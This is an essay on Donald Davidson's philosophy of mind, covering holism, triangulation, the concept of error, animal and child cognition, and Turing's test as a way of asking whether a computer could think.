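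The traveller can draw many conclusions from what she has learned. If the flight leaves only on Tuesdays and she reaches Turin on a Wednesday, she knows that she has missed it and must wait almost a week. If her ticket said Thursday, she would suspect a mistake. To draw these conclusions she relies on facts about weeks, tickets and aeroplanes, most of them too obvious to include in a timetable. The computer can give her the departure time without any of these facts.

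This is why Davidson says that the departure time is represented in the computer but the computer doesn't have the information. An answering machine may contain a message that the dentist has moved an appointment to Friday. The message represents this fact for anyone who plays it, but the machine doesn't believe anything about Friday. Davidson makes the same distinction for ends and strategies, so a chess program may contain a representation of the aim of winning without wanting to win.

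Davidson objects only that the airline computer has far too little of what people have. He accepts that we could in principle add the missing information, and he doesn't offer his objection as a proof that computers can't think.

More facts alone would not be enough, since a library contains more facts than any person knows and has no beliefs. Davidson says that beliefs and desires can exist only in "a very rich conceptual system", which suggests that the contents must bear on one another and on what the system does. If we told the computer that the airport was closed on Tuesdays, it should stop recommending the flight. In 1990 he said little about how such a system must be organised, though he later asked for a definite logical structure and an understanding of error. Whether present language models have this repertoire is a separate question from whether thought requires it.

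### Which other beliefs, and how many

In "The Problem of Objectivity", a lecture he gave at Leuven in 1994, Davidson considers someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake. She must have beliefs such as that a snake is an animal, has no feet, and is smaller than a mountain. She must also know that whatever is black isn't green, and that seeing something requires having eyes but doesn't require touching it. Davidson says the list of such beliefs is very large, if not infinite, but has no definite membership. She could lack any of several of them and still be thinking about a snake.

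Many of these beliefs must be true. Suppose a man says that "snakes" are made of metal, run on rails and stop at stations. We would conclude that he was talking about trains, and that most of what he believed about them was correct. Davidson accepts that almost any one of our beliefs may be false, but denies that most of them could be false together.

Davidson argues that having one thought requires at least some other beliefs. He imagines a creature whose only thought is that the sun is now shining. It stays out of the shade, puts things out to dry and wears sunglasses. He says we could easily design a machine that did all this, and we wouldn't be tempted to credit it with a thought. Before we said that the creature believed the sun was shining, we would want evidence that it understood what this meant. It would have to show that it could believe this mistakenly, and that it grasped the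 ideas of the sun, of shining and of now well enough to use them in other combinations. It couldn't do this without other beliefs.

A critic might say that the creature could have the thought without being able to show it. Davidson replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that we can have a thought without even the possibility of demonstrating that we grasp it. But his own argument assumes the opposite, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that a creature could have a single belief and no way of showing it.

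Even if every belief needs the support of others, it doesn't follow that it needs very many, because two beliefs might support each other. Davidson has to explain why such a small group would not be enough.

Davidson's example of Tuesday suggests why one thought might require many others. If all I know is that Tuesday comes after Monday and Monday comes before Tuesday, I don't know that either is a day. They could be two houses in a street. To rule this out, I need to know something about mornings and nights, or about what people do on different days. So an idea like Tuesday plausibly requires a large repertoire. It is less clear that a belief that something is hot needs as much support from other beliefs, because experience of hot things might provide some of that support.

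In the Leuven lecture, Davidson says that there can be no strict answer to how many beliefs are enough, and that it makes little sense to count thoughts. Anyone who can think that the water is drinkable, and who has the idea of "not", can also think that it isn't drinkable, that it isn't the case that it isn't drinkable, and so on forever.

### Fodor and Lepore's objection

The best-known attack on views like Davidson's is *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. They call a property "anatomic" if nothing can be the only thing that has it. In *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* (1993), Ludwig explains that being a letter of an alphabet is anatomic, because a mark counts as a letter only if it belongs to a system of letters. Fodor and Lepore call a property "holistic" if nothing can have it unless many other things do too. Being a sibling is anatomic but not holistic,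 because the world could contain just two siblings but not just one.

Davidson seems to need a way of saying which beliefs count if he is to move from the claim that a thought requires some other beliefs to the claim that it requires very many. Suppose a boy believes that his cat is asleep, that cats are animals, and that the cat next door belongs to Mrs Patel. The belief that cats are animals seems to help make his first belief a thought about a cat, while the belief about Mrs Patel doesn't.

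Philosophers once explained this difference by saying that some statements are analytic, or true because of what their words mean, and others are synthetic, or true because of how the world is. "A vixen is a female fox" would be analytic and "Vixens live in our wood" would be synthetic. Quine argued that no principled line separates the two kinds, and Davidson agrees.

Without that line, it is hard to hold that a thought requires very many other beliefs but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* gives the general form of the argument: some of the inferences we can draw with a word are part of its meaning, and if some are, all are, so all are. Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, traces the second premise to the failure of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. If nothing in principle separates the boy's belief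 about animals from his belief about Mrs Patel, then either both help to give his thought its content or neither does. If neither does, he might have been able to think about his cat without any other beliefs.

Ludwig reserves the word "holism" for the extreme view that each thought of a given kind depends for its content on every other thought of that kind. The consequences of this view are hard to believe. Two people could share one thought only if they shared them all, and a person who acquired one new belief would lose all her old ones. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, says that it would then be hard to understand how anyone could change her mind. A woman who once thought that whales were fish, and now thinks that they are mammals, would have lost the ability to think that whales are fish, rather than rejecting that belief.

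Fodor and Lepore also argue that the extreme view conflicts with how we understand phrases. Someone who knows what "rattling" and "snake" mean can work out what "rattling snake" means, but she can't infer from those meanings alone that rattling snakes are dangerous. If every inference we draw about rattling snakes were part of the phrase's meaning, she couldn't work out that meaning from the parts. We could avoid this problem by counting only analytic inferences as part of the meaning, but then we would need the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected.

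### Overlap without identity

Davidson never accepted the extreme view. He compares a person's beliefs to a spider's web, in which changing the tension at one point moves many other parts, but adjustments elsewhere can leave most of the web where it was. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held the extreme view, and argues that it contradicts itself. He calls the more moderate view "molecularism": to have one thought, we need some others from a range of related thoughts. Davidson's remarks about snakes fit this description well, although he calls his own view holism.

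Davidson thinks he can hold the moderate view without the distinction he has rejected, because giving up a firm line still leaves differences of degree. He says his belief that rain comes from condensing water contributes a great deal to his other beliefs about rain, while his belief that it is raining today probably contributes almost nothing, except to those that follow from it logically. This seems a good answer to the step from some to all, since the lack of an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald doesn't mean that everyone is bald.

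*Holophobia*, a reply to Fodor, also argues that a weaker distinction, between what a thinker treats as if it were analytic and what she doesn't, is enough to defeat the more radical kinds of holism. The boy would simply correct his belief if we told him that the cat next door really belonged to Mr Jones, but if we told him that cats weren't animals, he would probably wonder whether we meant cats.

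Davidson also doesn't have to name any belief that everyone must have. A committee may need ten of its thirty members present to vote, without needing any particular member. Similarly, a thought about a snake may require plenty of beliefs about snakes, and different people may meet that requirement with different beliefs. But a committee has a list of members, whereas beliefs are only more or less relevant to snakes, so this reply works only if differences in degree of relevance are enough.

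In "What Thought Requires" (pp. 137–138), Davidson denies that holism is so pervasive that no two people could share a concept in any sense that communication requires. He suggests that holism looks less alarming if we ask how an observer could work out what a creature thinks, rather than how the creature thinks of its own concepts. The observer doesn't need to find a belief exactly like her own. In the Leuven lecture, he explains that when we say two people have the same thought, we mean that their states of mind are similar enough for each to interpret the other.

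A vet knows far more about cats than the boy does, but when he tells her that his cat is under the shed, she looks there. She understands him because they agree about enough of what cats are and do, even though he has never heard of feline leukaemia. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, defends holism in a similar spirit, conceding that it has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe but arguing that it can avoid them in practice.

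Davidson holds that two people can think alike without there being any object that both their minds contain. We judge the likeness by how well they can make sense of each other. This is his answer to the objection that overlap brings identity back in, because if the vet and the boy overlap, they must share some beliefs, and we can ask what makes those beliefs the same.

This is good enough for conversation, but perhaps not for the kind of science Fodor wanted. A psychology with exact laws about beliefs needs a way to determine when two people have the same belief. Ludwig points out that on the extreme view, no such law could in fact cover more than one person at one moment. The moderate view allows only rough generalisations across people. This is a small problem for Davidson, because he never expected exact laws about thoughts.

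Ludwig also warns against inferring holism from the way we interpret people. An interpreter has to judge her account of a speaker as a whole, because each belief she attributes may affect how well the rest fit the evidence. But astronomers also judge their theories as wholes, and this doesn't show that a comet is a comet only because of its relations to other comets. Malpas, in *Davidson’s Holism*, quotes a remark that suggests Davidson's holism was about more than the method of interpretation: "My form of holism is mainly a logical constraint." Beliefs, unlike comets, can contradict one another, and Davidson thinks such relations help to make a belief the belief it is. This gives him a reason for holism that doesn't depend on how we collect evidence.

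### How a child could begin

If having any belief requires having many others, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire a first one. A newborn baby has no beliefs, so she would have to acquire many at once, and parents do not observe any such sudden change.

In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson concludes that mental features can't emerge in a sequence, at least if we describe them "in the usual mentalistic vocabulary". Intentional action can't come before belief and desire, because an action is intentional only if a belief and a desire explain it. Beliefs can't come one at a time, and he doubts that a creature could have beliefs without desires.

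We can still describe how a child changes. Davidson says that physics could in principle be used to describe every stage, though this wouldn't show which stages involved beliefs. We can also describe the child's movements and the sounds she makes. Davidson imagines training a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese". The word would mean nothing to the mouse. Infants first utter words in this way too, and he says that if they didn't, they would never come to have a language.

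This suggests that a child could begin by learning responses one at a time, as long as they aren't yet thoughts. A toddler's "dog" may start as a trained sound and come to express a belief as she learns more and her responses begin to support one another, although no single word completes the change.

Davidson thinks we have many vocabularies for describing mindless nature and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He suspects that this difficulty may be impossible to overcome. *Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture slides on the origins of mind, treats developing the missing vocabulary as a task for philosophers. Everyday and theoretical ways of describing minds are generally designed for adults, so research on how children come to know about objects and words will need new concepts.

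Davidson describes the boundary between thought and its absence in different ways, but his statements are compatible. In "Rational Animals" he says that holism makes the distinction between having some propositional attitudes and having none "dramatic", though he allows borderline cases. In "Turing's Test" he calls thoughtfulness a matter of degree, and in the Leuven lecture he sees little point in deciding just where thought begins. Two conditions can differ dramatically without an exact point where one becomes the other, as noon and midnight do.

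Davidson doesn't explain what it would be to have a thought to some degree. If a toddler says "dog" when she sees dogs, cats and horses, it seems better to say that our description only partly fits her than that she has half a belief. When she points at a horse and says "dog", she may be mistaking it for a dog, or she may be using "dog" for any animal with four legs. At first, her behaviour may not favour either description. As she learns more words and starts to correct herself, one of them will fit better.

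Davidson's comparison between language and measurement supports this answer. He says we use sentences to keep track of people's thoughts much as we use numbers to keep track of weights. In some kinds of measurement, not every relation between the numbers holds between the things measured. If the kitchen is at twenty degrees and the hall is at ten, the kitchen isn't twice as warm as the hall, even though twenty is twice ten. Likewise, when we say that the toddler thinks the horse is a dog, our sentence may contain distinctions that don't correspond to anything in her mind.

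If we have no good words for what lies between mindlessness and thought, it is harder for Davidson to say flatly, as he does, that dogs have no beliefs. The word "belief" doesn't clearly apply to a dog, but the dog may still have something partly like a belief. Davidson can reasonably say that we go too far when we credit the dog with thinking that the cat went up the oak, but he would need a further argument to show that nothing like thinking is going on in the dog.

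An engineer adding facts and skills to a computer might have the same trouble. Holism doesn't rule out installing the whole repertoire overnight, though Davidson would still require the computer to have learned from the world. If she added the repertoire gradually, she couldn't identify the entry that turned stored information into belief. For some time it might be misleading to say either that the computer believed the flight left on Tuesday or that it merely contained the information.

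## Structure, the idea of error and a second creature

In "What Thought Requires" (2001), Davidson says that, besides a large supply of connected beliefs, a computer would need a language with a certain logical structure, an understanding that one can be wrong, and interaction with a second creature in order to think.

Davidson begins the essay with a fly. A fly has a pair of small organs called halteres behind its wings. They evolved from hind wings and work as gyroscopes, and a fly crashes if they are removed. Davidson cites a 1998 paper in *Science* by Wai Pang Chan, Frederick Prete and Michael Dickinson, who found that the fly's visual system apparently connects to the halteres, which then control the wing muscles. This lets the fly distinguish the forces of the air on its wings from those caused by its own turning, and so escape the swatter.

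Someone who built a mechanical fly might well describe it as calculating these forces. Davidson says that in one sense it would be, but it would not be thinking about them. The real fly doesn't think about them either, because it reacts too fast to think. So he asks what would turn the kind of calculating that flies and computers do into thinking.

Sharper senses would not be enough to give the artefact concepts. A child can learn to pick out planets as the lights in the night sky that don't twinkle, without having a clear idea of what a planet is. Davidson says that having a concept means judging that things fall under it, which is more than reacting to them in a special way. Otherwise, an earthworm that avoids the cold would have the concept of cold.

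### Talk that needs objects

Davidson looks for the structure of thought in language, because he thinks that each mirrors the other. Suppose a creature's language has only two names and two predicates, which we translate as "Ann", "Ben", "sleeps" and "sings". It can form four sentences, and we can list the conditions under which each is true:

- "Ann sleeps" is true if and only if Ann is asleep.
- "Ann sings" is true if and only if Ann is singing.
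- "Ben sleeps" is true if and only if Ben is asleep.
- "Ben sings" is true if and only if Ben is singing.

The list treats each sentence as a single block. We could write it without saying that "Ann" refers to a person, or that "sleeps" applies to some things and not others. The same list would work if the creature used four coloured flags instead.

Now we add "not", "and" and "or". The creature can form infinitely many sentences, since it can always join two to make another. But to work out when each is true, we need only the list and some simple rules, such as that a sentence with "and" is true when both its halves are true. If Ann is asleep and Ben is singing, "Ann sleeps and Ben does not sing" is false because its second half is false. We still haven't matched any word with an object, so Davidson sees "no compelling reason" to credit this creature with an ontology, meaning a view of what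 things there are.

The word "something" makes a difference. Suppose that Ann is asleep and silent, Ben is awake and singing, and nobody else is about. "Something sleeps" is true and so is "Something sings", but "Something sleeps and sings" is false, because no single thing does both. We can't work out the truth of the longer sentence from the truth of the two shorter ones. We have to consider the objects themselves, using a relation between predicates and objects that the logician Alfred Tarski called satisfaction:

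- An object satisfies "x sleeps and x sings" if and only if it satisfies "x sleeps" and also satisfies "x sings".
- "Something sleeps and sings" is true if and only if at least one object satisfies "x sleeps and x sings".

The letter *x* works like the pronoun "it" in "Something sleeps, and it sings". Logicians call words such as "some" and "all" quantifiers, and Davidson believes that thought requires the structure they provide.

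If Ann and Ben were the only things in the world, we could still avoid talking about objects. "Something sleeps and sings" would be true just when either Ann did both or Ben did both, and we could use the original list. But if there were also a cat that nobody had named, the list would not cover it. The argument therefore depends on there being more things to talk about than names, as there are in any world we are likely to meet.

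The example shows that we can describe the simple language without mentioning reference, but it doesn't show that the speaker has no objects in mind. Davidson admits in a footnote that evidence might suggest that someone understands sentences she has never heard. A creature might learn three of the four sentences and then, without training, produce "Ben sings" the first time Ben sings. The comparison with flags would then fail, since nobody could work out the fourth flag from the other three. The creature would have to be treating its sentences as having parts. We would still have to find out whether it used "Ben" for a person or for whatever was going on in Ben's corner of the room.

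Davidson describes the same stages of language in "The Emergence of Thought", where he calls the step to quantifiers a leap but adds that we needn't be dogmatic about where thought begins. He is stricter in "What Thought Requires", where he says that a creature without the concept of an object lacks "even the rudiments of the framework of thought". He would also require concepts for places, times, properties, changes, kinds of thing, and cause and effect, though he says he has no definite list.

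Quantifiers are perhaps the easiest of Davidson's additions to install, but the structure they provide is not enough for thought, even if Davidson is right that thought requires it. An airline computer already handles "some" and "every" correctly when it tells a traveller whether some flight leaves for London on every weekday, yet its answers may be about flights only to the traveller.

### Being wrong by one's own lights

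An octopus can learn to react differently to a "V" and a "W". Suppose it gets food for touching the V, and one day it touches the W. We can say it made a mistake, and going without food may make it do better next time. Davidson asks what entitles us to say that it misapplied our concept rather than followed another one. Perhaps it goes by whether a figure has a sharp point at the bottom, in which case the W was a good choice. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that whatever the octopus does will accord with some rule. We, not the octopus, judge that the W was too unlike the earlier Vs.

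Davidson requires a thinking creature to be able to recognise its own errors. In "Rational Animals", he gives the example of believing that he has a coin in his pocket. If he is surprised to find no coin there, he comes to believe that his earlier belief was wrong. He therefore has the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes. The octopus might change its behaviour after a disappointment without having that idea.

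Davidson concludes that a creature that can't consider that it might be wrong has no thoughts at all. This is a big step, and Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, concedes that Davidson often asserted it without argument and that many commentators were unpersuaded. Plausibly, nothing can classify unless it could also misclassify, but a creature might be able to misclassify without knowing that it could, just as people can be rude without having the concept of rudeness.

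Davidson's best answer is that rude people have neighbours who do have the concept and whose standards apply to them. He thinks no such standard applies to the octopus. If we set aside our own preference for sorting Vs from Ws, we are left with a series of reactions and nothing that makes any of them wrong. This gives him a reason to look for some standard, but he still has to show that the creature itself must understand it.

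### The watchers and the lion

Davidson thinks that only other individuals can provide a standard against which a creature can check its reactions. He imagines two creatures that spot a lion and hide behind separate trees. Each can see the other hide, so each can connect the lion with the other's reaction. After this has happened a few times, one may hide when it sees the other hide, even if it hasn't seen a lion.

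Then one day they see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way, and one of them reacts as it normally does to a gazelle. Its reaction doesn't match its companion's and turns out to be a mistake.

Davidson calls this three-way arrangement triangulation. He had introduced the comparison in "Rational Animals", where he says that if he were bolted to the earth, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. Because he can move, he can take its direction from two places and work out the distance. For thought, two creatures stand at the two places, and language forms the line between them.

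In Davidson's account, the second creature helps to determine what a thought is about and makes the idea of error possible.

A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings shows most clearly why the first job is needed. In *The Second Person*, Davidson asks why we say that the dog responds to the bell, rather than to the vibration of the air near its ears or the stimulation of its nerves. The stimulation of its nerves seems the best answer, because the right stimulation would make the dog salivate even without a bell, whereas a bell has no effect if something blocks the sound.

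Davidson says that we choose the bell as the cause of the dog's response because we find it natural to group ringings of a bell together, just as we find the dog's salivations similar. We can't easily observe the stimulation of the dog's nerves, and if we could, we might not be able to say what one pattern had in common with the next except that a bell had caused both. If we trace one line from the dog to the cause of its response and another from ourselves to the cause of ours, the lines meet at the bell. Similarly, the watchers who see the lion have separate nerves and receive different particles of light, so the lion is the nearest thing that affects them both.

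Davidson thinks that without a second creature, the question of what a creature is responding to would have no answer, and he insists that the difficulty is not just one of finding out. In that case, he says, the creature's responses couldn't show that it was reacting to events at a distance rather than to events on its skin.

However, the nearest shared cause is not always the right one. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes two people on a sofa watching television. The nearest cause of both their reactions is the light in front of the screen, but they may be thinking about the screen itself, or about events in another country. Other shared causes include the signal in the cable and the Big Bang. Davidson can partly answer this, because he claims only that triangulation tends to pick out the right content for perceptual beliefs, and only in creatures that already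 have a network of concepts. Distinguishing the screen from the light then depends in large part on that network.

A shared object also has many aspects. The watchers could be responding to a lion, to a large animal or to something tawny. Davidson calls this the problem of width, as opposed to distance. He answers briefly in "The Emergence of Thought" that the relevant aspect is the one that typically causes responses other creatures recognise as similar. One creature's classifications therefore again depend on another's.

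The second job begins when the two reactions differ. Each watcher has come to expect a lion when the other hides, and that expectation can be disappointed. Davidson says that agreement creates a space in which the idea of truth can apply but doesn't define truth, so the majority can be wrong.

A mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone has made an error. Suppose a girl learning English looks at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may be correctly applying a concept that covers both. Her teacher can't tell which from this one sentence. If the girl also knows the word "udder", the teacher can check whether she expects an udder on whatever she calls a cow. Davidson thinks the girl fully grasps the difference between being right and being wrong only when she can explain errors, for example by saying that something looks green but isn't, or that she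 thought something was an oasis.

This is why he thinks triangulation needs language before it can produce thought. But the two speakers needn't share a language. Davidson says that if the only two speakers in the world were one who spoke Sherpa and one who spoke English, they could come to understand each other. They would have to interpret each other, but neither would need to copy how the other spoke.

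Davidson accepts that there are triangles among animals that have no language and, he thinks, no thoughts. Each fish in a school reacts almost at once to the movements of the rest. Some monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and monkeys that hear a call climb, run or hide to suit the danger, perhaps without having seen it. Davidson therefore says that the lion story, which he calls a "little skit", gives conditions that are necessary for having concepts, "though certainly not sufficient".

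### Burge's alternative

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, offers a simpler account in which the content of a perceptual belief is its normal cause. If lions have normally caused beliefs of a certain kind, those beliefs are about lions, and no second creature needs to be present.

Davidson objects that the belief has other normal causes. Light reaching the eye and activity in the nerves cause it just as regularly as lions do, so Burge's account would equally allow the belief to be about light or nerves. Burge replies that we can describe the relevant patterns of nerve activity only as those that lions cause. Davidson answers that this is a fact about which concepts we happen to have, and that "nature with its causal doings is indifferent to our supply of concepts". We can't explain how a creature comes to have concepts by assuming that the world is already sorted according to ours.

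Burge's view has more in its favour than Davidson allows. A creature may run when it sees a lion from the front, sees one from behind or hears one roar. Different nerves are active each time, but a lion is always present. The lion therefore seems to have a special place among the causes, whether or not anybody has a word for it. Davidson could reply that we have also decided to count all three runs as the same response. But the story of the two watchers relies on similar responses too, so if this is a difficulty for Burge, Davidson has to show how the second watcher removes it.

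Davidson would say that the watchers group the reactions themselves, because each reacts to the other's reactions, so no outside observer has to find the reactions alike. This is a real difference from Burge's solitary perceiver, although one could ask why a creature can't group its own reactions in the same way.

Davidson also says that Burge fails to explain error. Burge can say that a belief is false when something abnormal causes it, as when someone sees a gazelle at dusk and takes it for a lion. But the perceiver needn't realise that this has happened. Davidson's objection is therefore convincing only to someone who already accepts that a believer must understand what it is to be mistaken.

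### Whether two do better than one

Triangulation seems to presuppose the thought it is supposed to explain. Davidson says I can know that you are reacting to the same table as I am only if I know that you have the table in mind, and you have to know the same about me. We need to communicate to know such things, but people who can communicate about a table can already think about it.

Davidson doesn't claim to explain thought in terms of anything simpler, so he can accept that thought, language and triangulation arise together. Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen defend him this way in their book *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016). Verheggen, who wrote the part on thought and language, admits that the account is circular but calls it a "rich and complex circle" that includes the idea of objectivity as well as thought and language. A review of the book, with the same title,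 asks how much the circle includes and warns that "if it is too rich, the argument is lost."

A circle is harmless if Davidson wants to say only which abilities go together. He also needs to show that a lifelong solitary creature couldn't have them, and the circle gives him no help with that. Verheggen offers an argument for it, which we can shorten to five steps:

1. What a basic thought is about depends partly on what has typically caused thoughts like it.
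2. Any set of causes has endlessly many properties in common, so the causes alone can't settle which property the thought is about.
3. The thinker herself must therefore help to settle which causes count as similar.
4. To do this, she must distinguish between what seems similar to her and what really is similar, so she needs the idea of objective truth.
5. Someone who has never talked with anyone can't draw this distinction, because nobody else could ever overrule her.

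Verheggen argues that fixing what a thought is about and acquiring the idea of error each require the other. Most readers had treated them as separate tasks. Davidson merely asserted that belief requires the idea of error, and Verheggen's argument improves on this because steps 3 and 4 give a reason for it.

The dispute is mainly about step 5. Verheggen's book describes a solitary woman who has often found blackberries on a certain bush and one day finds none. She might conclude that she was wrong about the bush, or that she took a wrong turn and is at a different bush. Verheggen says that whichever conclusion she draws will be right according to the woman. But if two people disagree about the bush, neither can settle the matter just by saying so.

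Ludwig replies that the consequences of acting on a wrong conclusion will often show that it is wrong. If the woman decides that she took a wrong turn, she can go back to the fork and try the other path. His earlier paper *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) gives the example of someone who sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, he is closer and sees only a small withered tree. He also believes that men don't turn into trees and that trees don't take root in minutes, so he has to give up one of his beliefs. The idea that he was mistaken would be useful to him even if he had never met anyone.

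Davidson's own comparison with measuring distance supports Ludwig here. Measuring a distance this way takes sightings from two positions, but a man who isn't bolted to the ground can take both himself, one after the other, so he doesn't need a second person.

Verheggen could say that the solitary man is still the final judge of what he saw. But if two people agree that this is a different bush, and it is the same one, they are both wrong. A companion makes errors easier to notice and forces one to take another view seriously. It is much less clear that a companion provides an objectivity that hills, trees and empty bushes couldn't.

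Ludwig also compares one creature with two. He imagines that Robin, a physical double of you, forms by chance on a desert island from sand, sea water and coconuts. She seems to build a shelter, carves what looks like a face on a coconut and arranges stones to spell "HELP". When she finds no berries on a bush, she makes sounds like those of an English speaker complaining that some animal has eaten them. On another island, Robin has a companion called Friday, who formed in the same way. When she complains about the berries there, he seems to say that she is mistaken, because the bush from last week grew beside a different rock.

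We could easily interpret Robin as we would interpret you. Someone might object that a wildly different interpretation would fit everything she does equally well, so there is no fact about what she thinks. Ludwig answers that we could then interpret Friday in a similarly different way. The ordinary interpretations of Robin and Friday fit together when the two meet, so we should expect the strange ones to do so too. Adding Friday therefore doesn't help determine Robin's thoughts if her behaviour alone isn't enough.

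Like Swampman, Robin has no history when she appears, and for that reason alone Davidson would deny that she has thoughts. We can avoid the problem by supposing that everyone has spent ten years on the islands, with Robin alone on hers. Ludwig's question about what Friday contributes remains the same.

Verheggen answers that Ludwig begs the question by imagining a solitary creature who already behaves just like a speaker of English, without explaining how this is possible. She also rejects his plan to compare one creature with two by watching from outside. She thinks we can understand what conversation contributes only from the point of view of its participants, and that an interpreter who could never interact with the pair couldn't understand them either.

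This protects the argument from Ludwig's comparison, but since Davidson says that thoughts depend on public facts, a sceptic may reasonably ask which public fact about the pair makes the difference. Ludwig also suggests that Davidson could make a small concession, keeping the claim that a thinker must be *able* to speak to others and interpret them but dropping the claim that it must actually have done so. On this weaker view, a computer that had never met anyone might not need a second creature in order to think, provided that it was ready to take part in a conversation.

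Ludwig also questions step 1. Davidson assumes that something must determine what thoughts are about, but one could instead hold that being about something is a basic feature of minds that has no further explanation. Verheggen replies that we shouldn't give up looking for an explanation too soon, which is good advice but doesn't show that there is one to find.

### Animals and young children

Animals that correct their mistakes seem to threaten Davidson's account. The reviewer of Myers and Verheggen's book points out that rats and many other animals make maps of their surroundings, and that animals can correct perceptual errors by recalibrating, as Joëlle Proust described in 1999. Verheggen answers that these abilities don't give an animal the fine distinctions between aspects of an object that concepts require. The reviewer complains that Davidson's argument is a priori and doesn't address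 what psychologists have found.

Recalibration alone wouldn't count against Davidson's view. An autofocus camera detects a blurred image and moves its lens, but nobody supposes that it thinks it was wrong. To refute him, an animal would have to do something better explained by its recognising an error than by its adjusting to one. He doesn't say what an animal without language could do to show that it recognises an error. If nothing could show this, experiments on such animals can neither refute nor support his view.

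In *The Ontology of Cognitive Systems*, Ravenscroft (2006) discusses experiments in which all seven capuchin monkeys tested learned to sort items into classes. Monkeys also learned to select items in order from three categories, each with three examples. He argues that such abilities may not depend on language to develop, and hopes to modify Davidson's requirement that a believer have beliefs about beliefs.

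These results bear on Davidson's claim that a concept involves responding to things *as* members of a class, since a monkey that works through categories in order seems to be doing more than reacting separately to nine pictures. But the results don't show that the monkey understands what it would be to put a picture in the wrong class. Davidson would therefore not credit the monkeys with concepts, although someone who thinks that concepts require only skilled sorting would.

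The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argues in "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000) that animals can have simple thoughts, the kind they can express without words, and that a creature can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. A dog can show by its behaviour that it expects a walk now, but hardly that it expects one next Thursday. If Glock is right, Davidson could keep much of what he says about complicated thoughts without denying that dogs can think at all.

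Young children make the requirement look too demanding. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. They asked where the boy would look for it. Three-year-olds generally pointed to the cupboard where the chocolate was, as if they didn't understand that the boy could have a false belief. Yet it is hard to deny that a three-year-old who goes to the right cupboard believes there is chocolate in it.

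Davidson might answer that the children understand error but can't apply the idea to a story. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person searched in a place that didn't fit her false belief, though later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. He could also return to his view that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree. A three-year-old would then be partway to having beliefs, which many parents would find harder to accept than that his requirement fails.

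### One requirement or several

We can use Davidson's method to ask whether structure, the idea of error and a second creature are separate additions, by trying to imagine each without the others.

An airline computer can handle "some" and "every" without understanding that it could be wrong, so the formal part of the structure does not require the idea of error. Thought about objects may require it, however. If Davidson is right that having any concept involves the idea of error, then nothing that lacks this idea could think about flights, even if it could process symbols for them.

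Conversely, many thoughts about error need the structure. A speaker who says "I thought it was an oasis" uses "it" for a single thing that looked like an oasis and wasn't one. A creature whose sentences worked like coloured flags couldn't say this. But some errors involve no object. Somebody who hears drops on the roof and then sees a neighbour's sprinkler can think that it seemed to be raining and wasn't. She needs a way to contrast how things seem with how they are, but she doesn't need to keep track of a particular thing. So the idea of error might be possible in a simpler language than Davidson allows.

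Monkeys with alarm calls can react to one another and to a shared world without structure or the idea of error. But once Davidson requires the two creatures to use language and to recognise their disagreements, the second creature is no longer a separate addition, because that requirement already includes both. If Verheggen is right, nobody could have the idea of error without having talked with someone, so an engineer who wanted to add it to a computer would have to give the computer someone to talk with. If Ludwig is right, the computer could acquire the idea alone, by finding that a path it expected to lead to the berries led somewhere else.

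## How anyone could tell that the additions had been made

Suppose some engineers claim to have made every addition Davidson asks for. They say their computer has a large supporting repertoire, can recognise its own mistakes, and has learned from the world and from other speakers. We could check by living alongside the computer for a year or two and trying to make sense of it, as we would with a foreign lodger. Davidson considers two much quicker tests and argues that neither works. He rejects questioning the computer through a keyboard in "Turing's Test", and reading its program in the last ten pages of "Representation and Interpretation".

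### Turing's game and Davidson's changes to it

Turing's 1950 proposal adapted a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then puts a computer in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator does any better. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, quotes Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

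Davidson sympathises with Turing's reason for using typed messages, which is to hide things like voice and looks that shouldn't affect the verdict. He also defends Turing against the charge of behaviourism, roughly the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. Turing assumes only that other people must have access to the evidence for thought. If they didn't, we would be just as unsure whether anyone we know can think.

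In this version the interrogator learns how two hidden things respond to his questions, but the score depends on more than thought. Davidson says that even a pebble connected to a terminal would get a score, perhaps a fair one, since the interrogator might take it for an especially truculent woman. Tricks can also raise the score. Akoğlan describes a 1991 contest in which a program called PC Therapist persuaded five of the ten judges that it was human, with whimsical replies that hid its inability to hold a coherent conversation. The score also depends on how clever the woman is. And a machine might think but still lose every round, if nobody could mistake its way of thinking for a person's.

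Davidson therefore drops the woman, so that the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it thinks. Because they communicate only by keyboard, the interrogator can find out that the object thinks only by finding out what it thinks. We can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any of their particular thoughts. If we see a stranger asleep on a train, for example, we know that she is a thinking creature because we can see that she is a person.

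Suppose the interrogator learns that the object uses correct English grammar, that its answers are sensible and fit his questions and one another, and that it appears to know about the world. Davidson says this can't all be chance. Knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for the answers, so there is thought behind them somewhere. If we truthfully tell the interrogator that nobody is typing the replies, he can rule out a hidden person. But he can't rule out that a programmer understood English and gave the object only rules for connecting words with other words. In the same way, a lift doesn't mean anything when its recorded voice announces that the doors are closing. The words have a meaning and are usually true because somebody who knew English recorded them and somebody else wired up the lift.

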